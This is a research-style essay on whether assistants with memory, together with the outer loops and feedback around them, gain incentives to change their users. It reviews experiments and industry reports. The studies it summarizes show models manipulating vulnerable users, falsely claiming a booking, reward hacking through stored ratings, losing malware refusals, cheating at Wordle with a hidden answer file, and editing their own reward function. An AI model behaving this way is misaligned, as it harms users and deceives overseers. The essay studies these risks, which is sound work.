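| Value myopia | giving up accuracy now for accuracy later | no, because training also adjusts earlier computation to help with later words |
| Consequence-blindness | choosing an output for its effects | in theory yes, because the training text already exists |

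Chess illustrates the first row, because a model can better predict a strong player's next move if it works out how the opponent will respond. But models don't always look ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a path-finding task on which next-word predictors tend to take local shortcuts instead of planning, and one analysis in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found plans tied mainly to the next few words.

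The evidence on the second row is mixed. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models so that later words could not shape earlier computation. In an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinary models do some early computation that is useful only later. In real language modelling, their results better fitted the simpler explanation that the features most useful now also happen to be useful later. Early preparation did increase with model size.

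The third row matters most for auto-induced distributional shift. A model can look many words ahead without favouring outputs that make the future easier to predict. A comment under the post on myopia gives an example in which a model predicts two numbers in turn. Whenever the first number is 0, the second is also 0, and otherwise the second is hard to predict. A model trying to make its second prediction easier would output 0 first. Pretraining creates no incentive to do this, because the true first number is already in the data and the model's guess cannot change it.

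The same reasoning applies to a write policy that learns only by imitating notes people have written, but not to everything developers do to an assistant. The post points out that consequence-blindness partly fails when the training text comes from language models. It also notes that developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model's own outputs earn rewards. If those rewards depend on how a conversation continues, the model's effect on the other person can affect its score.

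### Old dispositions in frozen weights

The main reply to the negative view is that a system can choose actions for their later effects without learning as it acts. A chess program with fixed weights will still give up a pawn for an attack ten moves later, because its training favoured such moves. The 2020 definitions allow a system to keep pursuing an incentive after its training ends.

Suppose a developer trains a write policy with simulated users, who rate the assistant higher once it becomes their main confidant. Training favours notes that steer later conversations towards loneliness and away from friends. The developer then freezes the policy and releases it. Real users' ratings don't change the weights, but the policy writes the same kind of note about each new user. Nobody has shown that a commercial assistant was trained this way. By the causal-diagram criterion, the policy had an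 incentive to influence the user during training, and freezing the weights preserved what it learned from that incentive.

Training only on immediate results may not be enough to avoid this, and one of the 2020 experiments shows why. Krueger and colleagues had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where players choose to cooperate or defect, against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next.

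| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

A program trained only on the current round's reward should learn to defect. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But one of the learning methods, a form of Q-learning, mostly repeats its last move, so defecting usually follows defection and earns −½, while cooperating usually follows cooperation and earns 0. The program's estimates of the two moves can end up about equal, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

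The program's score did not reward long-term results, and no slower outer loop chose between versions of it. It still learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward in a way that improved its later situation, because it treated a correlation as an effect of its current move. If it were frozen at that point, it would keep cooperating. A write policy could learn to do something similar if earlier notes had already put the users in its training data in a good mood.

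Such behaviour can also come from imitation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a consequence-blind model can still reproduce the behaviour of people who seek power, because it has learned to predict them. By the same logic, a model trained on messages from salespeople who cultivate their customers could write notes that do the same, even though its training never rewarded it for a sale.

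Freezing a model prevents further learning in the weights but doesn't remove the dispositions it already has. The negative view is still right that freezing limits where new behaviour can come from. If lonely users give better ratings, a frozen model can't discover this and adjust its weights to make more users lonely. Unless it is retrained or learns from context, its effects on users come from the dispositions it had on release, combined with the contents of its notes.

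The view also sets a sensible standard of evidence. Even large drift in users doesn't show that anything had an incentive to cause it, as the random recommender example shows. Anyone who claims that an assistant's memory has such an incentive should be able to identify the score and the process that create that incentive.

Testing the released model would not settle the question by itself. A developer could give the frozen assistant simulated users who dislike being reminded of personal details, and start each user with an empty memory store. If the assistant keeps saving the same details, it isn't adapting to these users, but the habit could be either a harmless by-product of training or one that training rewarded for its effect on people. The developer would have to look at how training scored the habit to tell which.

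## The view that the optimizer is the training and product process around the model

To find out how training scored a habit, a developer has to examine the process that produced the released model. On a third view, that process is the optimizer. A company releases a version of its assistant, collects ratings and usage figures, and uses them to train or choose the next one. Each released model may be frozen, but these results determine which models, prompts and write policies replace it. An incentive hidden from every version may therefore be revealed to the process that selects among them.

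The theory comes from Krueger and colleagues' 2020 work on the outer loop. Applying it to assistant memory is an inference, because their experiments used small artificial learners and a simulated news recommender. Since then, however, several companies have described using ratings and return visits to choose between chatbots.

### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding an outer loop could change a learner's behaviour even if its score stayed the same. Their main outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and ranks them after a set number of steps, called the interval. It then overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy includes everything the original had learned, so a habit that scores well can spread directly through the population.

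One of their two tests is a prediction problem in which a learner guesses two numbers each round. Both numbers are drawn at random around zero, and the loss is the squared error. Within a single round, the best guess for each number is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other number's variance falls to zero in the next round, so a guess of 0 for it will be exactly right.

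Guessing 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss on that number. It also lowers the expected loss on the other number in the next round by σ², that number's normal variance. If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that always guesses just above 0.5 does better overall than one that always guesses 0. If a learner trains only on the current round's loss, which doesn't include the later reduction, training pulls its guess back to 0.

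The other test is the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. If C is 1 when the program cooperates and 0 when it defects, the rewards in that game follow the formula

reward = C(previous) − ½C(now) − ½

Suppose a program cooperates with probability p in every round. Its average reward is p − ½p − ½ = ½(p − 1), which is −½ if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Training on the current round's reward alone lowers p. But when an outer loop compares programs, those with a high p score better because they usually cooperated in the previous round too.

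In the experiments, ordinary learners almost never picked up the long-term strategy in either test without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. Larger populations made it more likely that some learner would behave unusually and score well, and shorter intervals between outer-loop steps gave the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

More surprisingly, programs sometimes kept cooperating even when the interval was a single round, so that the outer loop ranked them on immediate reward alone. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five programs that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the program it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ because it had just defected.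 The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy, which doesn't increase the number of defectors.

Two further experiments tested this explanation. One used a different outer loop, which adjusted the programs to raise their total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. The other was the Q-learning experiment, in which a correlation kept three of five programs cooperating without an outer loop.

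The Q-learning result depended on a special start, in which Krueger and colleagues set the first state to "cooperated" and gave each program one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. With this start, 10 of 30 programs mostly cooperated in a larger set of runs, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. Without such a start, the programs always learned to defect. Population-based training produced cooperation without a special start.

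### The recommender simulation and context swapping

The simulated news recommender has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The loyalty of that type of reader, which determines how often they arrive, then changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article. Their interest in that article's topic always rises, by 0.003 before rescaling.

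Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, with and without population-based training. Every 10 steps, this outer loop copied the recommenders that best predicted clicks. With it, accuracy rose sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. A single type of reader typically dominated the audience within a few hundred steps.

Accurate recommenders might cause more shift with or without the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more shift than those without it, but below 60% they caused less. This suggests that a recommender has to predict its readers fairly well before selection can favour changing them. The results held only if the starting audience was evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual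 interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" also tests context swapping, which is meant to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the rival that arrives next. Cooperation no longer improves a learner's own rank, so the outer loop stops favouring it.

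In both tests, context swapping returned behaviour almost to what it was without an outer loop. It also kept play in the Q-learning runs from becoming mostly cooperative. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not significantly change the shift under population-based training, and without an outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendations for one audience may not be the best for another.

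### What a company selects when it tests memory

The parts of these experiments have rough counterparts in a product with memory.

| In the 2020 experiments | In a memory product |
|---|---|
| A learner | One version of the product, including its model, system prompt and write policy |
| A copy of the environment | A user, with her habits and her memory store |
| The performance measure | Ratings, conversation length or the share of users who return |
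| The interval | The length of a product test, or the time between releases |
| Copying the best over the worst | Releasing the winning version to everyone |

Unlike most of the 2020 learners, a frozen version does not train between rounds of selection, but it is still subject to the outer loop. The five programs in the worked example didn't train either, and copying alone kept defection from spreading.

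A short test is only a partial safeguard. A one-day comparison between two groups of new users can't detect a change that takes a month to appear. But if each group has already used its version for six months, the same comparison can favour the version that has changed its users. The single-round interval had the same problem, because immediate rewards still reflected earlier moves.

Which memory policy a company chooses can depend on what it measures. In an invented example, a company tests two policies for what its assistant saves about users. The plain policy saves facts that help with tasks, such as a user's diet and the software she uses. The intimate policy also saves her worries and unfinished stories, and the assistant asks about them next time. Users give a positive rating to 80% of answers under both policies. After 30 days, 40% of users on the plain policy come back, compared with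 46% on the intimate policy.

The two policies tie on same-session ratings, so a team that selects on those ratings might release either, while a team that selects on 30-day return will release the intimate one. With 10,000 users on each policy, 600 more people return to the intimate assistant, a difference far larger than chance would explain. But the figures don't show why people came back. They may find the intimate assistant more useful, or they may have started confiding in it instead of their friends. Selection by return rate would favour the intimate policy in both cases.

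### Assigning users or assigning sessions

The company finds the difference in return rates only if each user stays on one policy for the whole month. Let k be the share of her sessions that used the intimate policy, and suppose that her chance of returning is

P(return) = 0.40 + 0.06k

When the company assigns each user to a single policy, k is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so the gap is the full 6 percentage points. If the software instead chooses a policy at random at the start of every session, most users end up with k near ½ and a 43% chance of returning. With ten sessions per user, those whose last session used the intimate policy have had, on average, one more intimate session than the others, so the gap between the two groups is only 0.6 points.

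Random assignment by session therefore hides most of the long-run effect from the company, but the average user's chance of returning is still 3 points higher than it would be under the plain policy. If the intimate policy works by making people dependent, everyone in the test is now slightly more dependent.

Choosing a policy for each session resembles context swapping, but a memory store complicates it. If both policies share a store, the intimate notes are still there when the plain policy takes over, and the assistant may ask about the user's worries in that session too. The plain policy then gets some of the credit for the other policy's notes. This weakens the incentive to write notes that change the user, but also the incentive to write useful ones, and the company can no longer tell which policy is better at the job it built memory to do.

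If each policy has its own store, a useful note helps only the policy that wrote it, while a change in the user's habits affects sessions under both. In principle, that would preserve the incentive to write good notes and reduce the incentive to change people. But the separation would be imperfect. If warm questions have made a user want to talk about her worries, the policy with notes about those worries gains more from the change than the other policy does. The assistant would also lose access to some notes whenever the policy switched, so it might remember her mother's operation on Monday but not on Tuesday.

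This design extrapolates from context swapping, which failed in the recommender experiments because the audiences grew apart. Personal memory deliberately makes each user's situation different, so the design could fail for the same reason.

### Ratings as a reward at OpenAI

Companies use results from users to shape later models. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on how users can exploit feedback to plant false knowledge in a model, notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback. The best-known failure of this practice occurred at OpenAI in April 2025.

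On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

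User reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. Such tests compare ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

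OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory broadly increases it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of memory, so at least one memory-related change went through a process in which user ratings affected both training and release. OpenAI doesn't say whether that change affected what ChatGPT saved or only how the model used saved information.

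The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is strong evidence that companies select models based on user ratings, but weak evidence that they favor models that change users. Flattery can earn an immediate thumbs-up from someone whose tastes don't change. In its first post on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

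Using a longer time horizon could help or make things worse, depending on what the company measures. Checking whether users are better off after three months might catch a harmful version, but a reward for getting them to return after three months would give the outer loop the kind of long-term signal that revealed hidden incentives in the 2020 experiments.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and deception problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The promised checks could stop a bad version from reaching users, but training could still favour the same behaviour.

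At OpenAI, too, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. The article also describes a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of 2025. These press accounts describe company-wide goals and don't connect return rates to any decision about what ChatGPT should remember.

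### Retention and engagement at companion apps

Companies that make companion apps have documented the practice more openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tuned an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. According to the paper, commercial operators will often try to optimize retention as their overall measure. Chai's usual target was the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

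They did not change the chatbot's weights. Instead, the chatbot usually drafted four replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one to send. They trained three reward models to predict different reactions and compared each with a version that had no reward model. Each version had its own group of new users for 30 days so that the company could measure retention properly.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
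|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. A team selecting on conversation length would therefore have kept a different version from one selecting on retention, much as in the invented example of the two write policies. Irvine and colleagues then used the combined prediction when they tested larger reward models. The 30-day results had influenced which immediate reactions the next reward models learned to predict.

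None of this shows that Chai's chatbots changed anyone. People may have returned because the replies were better. Irvine and colleagues did not study memory or measure users' preferences or habits before and after. Their results do show that a company can select for long-term behaviour without updating the chatbot's weights.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a similar way to compare chatbots, based on how much time each group of users spends with them. The method fits a curve with two numbers, one for the overall level of engagement and one for how quickly engagement fades. If a company chose between chatbots by the fading rate, it would be selecting on what happens to users over time, even if it never looked at any user's preferences.

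The fullest recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For each release, it randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic on each, and measured the results for a week. The main measures were how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did.

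Seven of the eight versions improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the model and 19.4% in how much they used it. Meta also used conversations with the released model to prepare data for the next one. Apart from Chai's retention tests, this process is the closest published counterpart to population-based training with real users as the environment, although Nie and colleagues don't describe a policy for writing memories.

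After version 12, the one disappointing release, the outer loop used real engagement to correct the training signal. Meta's reward models had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, well above the usual range, but in the live test the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they began to treat win rates above 65% as a warning. As a result, later versions followed what users did more closely than the reward model alone would have required.

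### Training that singles out susceptible users

An outer loop that rewards average ratings could still produce a model that treats some people very differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had a model talk to the users, collected positive and negative ratings, and retrained the model on those ratings. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training.

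In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as using drugs or stealing, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to act on those urges. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from personal traits described in its context, even when gullibility was no longer among those traits.

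A memory store could supply such descriptions. Williams and colleagues contrast users with paid annotators. A model normally knows nothing about the annotators, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A model that has notes about a user can learn to treat her differently. In their discussion, they also suggest that ChatGPT's memory could let users train a model, perhaps by accident, to behave harmfully only with their own profiles. Their experiments did not include a memory system.

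The therapy results don't clearly involve auto-induced distributional shift, although Williams and colleagues connect this kind of behaviour with it. Each conversation had a single turn, and the model found and exploited a weakness that the susceptible users had from the start.

Another set of conversations comes closer, because the model's advice changed what users did and this raised their later ratings. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and those who did it had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to talk users into it by leaving out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic, since they had decided in advance that the harmful choice would feel good.

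The safeguards often failed. The harmful behaviour mostly remained even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In a flight-booking task where the booking tool was broken, the model learned to claim it had booked the flight. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data stopped the false claims, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, especially when only 2% of users were susceptible. A company that looked only at average results might therefore select such a model without realizing how it treated a small group. But language models played the users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. Their work is good evidence that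 models can quickly learn to identify vulnerable users during training, but it has little bearing on whether training would make users more vulnerable over months.

### Whether the selection is strong enough to matter

Someone who accepts all this can still doubt that it applies to memory. Krueger and colleagues, who tried populations of up to 1,000, found that population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce cooperation. A company might compare only two or three versions every few weeks. Eight yes-or-no release decisions can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, which is very little guidance for something as complicated as changing people through notes.

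The reply is that companies don't rely on release decisions alone. Training adjusts billions of weights using many rated or predicted responses, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful habits appeared within a few rounds of retraining. But the published examples suggest that selection is strongest when it uses the shortest periods.

| Process | What it adjusts | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
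| Training with ratings at OpenAI | Model weights | User ratings, alongside other rewards | One response |
| Training at Meta, from Nie and colleagues | Model weights | Mainly annotators' preferences | One response |
| Release tests at Meta, from Nie and colleagues | Choice of version | Regularity and amount of use | 7 days |
| Retention tests at Chai, from Irvine and colleagues | Choice of reward model | Share of users who return | 30 days |

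Meta's training optimized only the next reply to a fixed piece of conversation. Its signals from users included whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes, but trained annotators supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues regard using user signals in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem. The week-long tests could select for slower effects on people, but only from a handful of candidates.

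Long-term results can still influence the stronger process. At Chai, one kind of reward model did best in the retention test, and it could then shape millions of individual replies. A company could do the same with memory by finding that a certain kind of note predicts retention and training its write policy to produce such notes. Each note would earn an immediate score, so the training would look short-sighted, but the company would have chosen that score for its long-term effect on users.

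Retraining on recent conversations adds another route. If one version makes its users fonder of warm replies, their later ratings will favour warmth, and the next version will learn from those ratings. This can happen without a month-long product test, but it requires the earlier version to have changed its users, which none of the industry reports tried to measure.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer because no public source shows that a company chose a write policy on the grounds that it changed users. OpenAI does not mention ratings or return visits in its account of how it evaluates memory, and selecting a write policy only on those evaluations would create no incentive to change users.

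OpenAI may base its releases on more than those evaluations. For ordinary model updates, it also looks at ratings and patterns of use, and the April 2025 update, which included changes to memory, went through that process. The public record therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI selects memory systems purely for accuracy or also favours those that bring people back.

The view is most convincing as an explanation of how an incentive could arise without any single model learning from its users. The outer loops exist, and some select on retention. To show that one has revealed an incentive for memory to change users, an investigator would need the company's records of which write policies it compared, how long each user stayed on one policy, and which metrics it used to choose the winner. If the winning policy led only because it recalled facts better, the incentive would be to improve the memory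 store. If it still led among users who received equally accurate answers, the company would have reason to examine how else its notes affected users.

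## Whether a frozen model with memory and feedback optimizes on its own

An outer loop needs a company to compare versions of its product and release the winner. A frozen model might raise its score without an outer loop if the software around it records how people reacted to its earlier answers. The argument that a frozen model has no incentive to shift anything assumes that it can't learn from what users do. The weights can't, but the model and its memory store together may be able to.

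### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to answer complaints. On Monday a customer complains about a late parcel, the agent offers a refund, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The software saves the complaint, the refund and the rating in one entry. On Tuesday someone else complains about a late parcel. The software retrieves Monday's entry and adds it to the model's context, and the model offers another refund. The model's weights haven't changed, but the agent's behaviour has shifted toward the action that was rated highly.

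Ordinary training has parameters, an update rule that changes them after each result, and an objective that determines which results count as better. In the shop, the memory store corresponds to the parameters, the write policy to the update rule, and the recorded star ratings to the objective. In the earlier equation for the store, W now takes the rating as an extra input.

The analogy is loose in one respect. A training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to improve the score, whereas a write policy is often just a language model instructed to write down a lesson. The lesson may be wrong, or the frozen model may not follow it.

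*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that improves by editing its own library of skills, puts the idea formally. The agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes action a in situation s, is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

M is the memory store, c is one entry in it, and the sum runs over all entries. μ is the probability that the system retrieves c, and p is the probability that the language model takes action a with c in its context. Freezing the weights fixes p, but π can still change because each write changes M and therefore what the system can retrieve.

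In an invented example, the shop's memory store holds one entry about a refund that earned five stars and another about an explanation of the delivery policy that earned three. The model offers a refund 90% of the time with the refund entry in its context and 20% of the time with the other. If the system retrieves each entry half the time, the agent offers refunds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of cases. If the system starts to favour highly rated entries and retrieves the refund entry 80% of the time, the figure rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

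### Learning without new weights

In *Memento-Skills*, each skill in the agent's library is a folder of instructions, prompts and code. For each task, the agent retrieves a skill, carries it out, receives a verdict on the result and updates the library. The system tracks each skill's success rate. After a failure, a language model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it, and if that skill's success rate has fallen too low, the system builds a new skill. The system can also test a revised skill on a made-up case and restore the old version if the new one fails.

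The paper treats this as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Writing to memory records how well a skill worked, and reading from memory applies the improved skill. The system beat a static baseline by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

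This is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants because the judge is given the correct answer, which users rarely have. The system also isn't entirely frozen, since it trains the component that chooses which skill to retrieve. *Memento-Skills* cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, this kind of learning converges on the best way to retrieve entries, but the proof doesn't show that a language model's rewrites improve the entries.

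Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested feedback more directly. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each and could search about 700 policy documents. A request counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. In the baseline condition, the agent kept nothing between attempts. In a second condition, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a lesson. In a third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

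| Mistral Large, an open-weights model | Average success rate | Requests solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Memory with a pass or fail verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Memory with corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |

With corrections, the success rate was 2.6 times the baseline, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 requests that it had never solved without memory. On the first attempt, the agent solved 5 to 9 requests in each of the three conditions. By the fourth attempt, it solved 23 with corrections, while the baseline stayed flat. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

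Only the memory carried anything from one attempt to the next, so this is good evidence that a frozen model with a memory can learn. In another test, each model used the memory the other had built, and both did better than they had without memory. Mistral Large did better with Claude's memory (28.9%) than with its own. The text therefore contained what the system had learned, which could be transferred to a model that had never received the feedback.

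The headline figure is weaker evidence about ratings because it comes from corrections, which contain the answer. A user's thumbs-up is closer to feedback that gives only a verdict, which gave 1.6 times the baseline and converted only 5 of the 84 unsolved requests. With that feedback, the agent has to find a good action by trial and error before it can store one. The results also call for caution because Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, they ran each condition once, and the feedback was always right. The agent also met the same requests repeatedly, so the results don't show how well it would handle new kinds of request.

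### When the stored rating is the wrong target

In the banking test, a good verdict meant that the agent had done its job. Customer ratings are less reliable, since a customer may give five stars for a refund she wasn't owed. This can lead to what Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call "deployment-time reward hacking", in which an agent with fixed weights picks up a shortcut that its memory associates with past success and uses it against the real interests of users or the business.

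They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed earlier actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance and advice to breathe deeply, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the same to a new patient who had been shot. In a customer-service example, the agent learns that refunds are followed by good feedback and starts offering them to people who haven't asked.

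Shao and colleagues tested seven models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Gemini was the most susceptible of the seven and GPT-5 the least. Without the stored histories, no model took a harmful shortcut, so the histories must have caused the behaviour.

The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so no agent had to discover the shortcut, notice that it worked and save it. The 40 cases therefore test only the later part of the loop, in which the model reads a record and acts on it. They show that leading models will follow a stored link between an action and approval even where it obviously doesn't apply, but not how often such a link would form in normal use.

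In a further simulation of the whole loop, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with customers for 100 rounds and was given ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and then adopted a rule linking refunds with high ratings. This is the closest published match to the shop example, though the customers were simulated, and with only ten test requests, one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points.

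Shao and colleagues also report that a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused fewer requests to write malicious software after it wrote notes summarizing strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had the notes to 54.4% with them in its context. This is strong evidence that harmless-looking memories can weaken a model's safeguards, but it isn't evidence of optimization. Nobody had rewarded the agent for writing malware, and the notes came from fixing ordinary bugs, so the lost refusals look like a side effect, as with the overbroad notes about skipping checks.

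The researchers then told the models to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. The average rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%. A stored rating therefore doesn't control the model's behavior as directly as a changed weight would. The model still has to act on what it reads, and one sentence in the prompt can change how readily it does so.

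Earlier training also matters. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the memory cases to compare models before and after self-play, in which a model trains on tasks it sets itself. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted the shortcuts 61.0% of the time before self-play and 34.1% after it. When a separate model supervised the training, resistance rose to 73.2%. Self-play made one small coding model slightly more resistant. These experiments changed the models' weights, so they don't test learning through memory, but they suggest that two frozen models could respond very differently to the same store of ratings.

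### Demonstrations from 2024 and a follow-up

Researchers had seen something similar before memory became common in assistants. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, with its weights fixed, play both an author who revised college application essays and a judge who scored them and suggested changes. After five rounds, the judge's scores had risen well above those of human readers, who used the same scoring guide and thought the last revisions had made the essays worse.

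The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human readers did tend to like its later revisions. Both models are now very old, and the feedback stayed within one conversation instead of passing through a memory store. The study shows that feedback in the context can push a frozen model towards optimizing a flawed score, but it provides little evidence about how strongly current assistants would respond.

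Another early paper, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game their instructions by repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts. The paper calls this "in-context reinforcement learning" and argues that it helps a model find rare strategies it might not try on its first attempt. When the researchers added reflection to a training method that does update weights, GPT-4o-mini became more likely to learn such strategies, including editing its own reward function. Strategies that a model discovers in context can therefore end up in the weights of a later version.

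*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test. Models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with everything from earlier games still in their context. The researchers had hidden a file containing the answer, and opening it counted as cheating. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they found and used the file. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Two other models, from the Qwen and Kimi families, never cheated in this set-up.

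A simpler explanation could account for the pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive". Finding the file takes exploration, but after that its location is in the context, so opening it again takes almost no effort. Either way, we would expect this behavior from a learner with memory, since one success makes the same action more likely next time. The experiment covered one game, with 20 runs for each of the three models. It also kept a full record of play, whereas an assistant would normally keep selected notes.

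### Memory that makes agents worse

If memory were a dependable optimizer, more experience should lead to better results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that it often doesn't. They took 19 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They then had it work through the same puzzles with the correct solutions available, rewriting its stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds of this its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's abstract says that the model fails on 54% of them, but the results in the body put the failures at about 46%.)

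A drop from 100% exaggerates the damage somewhat, because choosing puzzles that a model has already solved selects for good luck as well as ability. Zhang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by running the experiment ten times on a wider set of puzzles. Average accuracy still fell substantially, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Newer models that controlled their own memories did better for a while. In this test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes over 400 steps.

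| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point.

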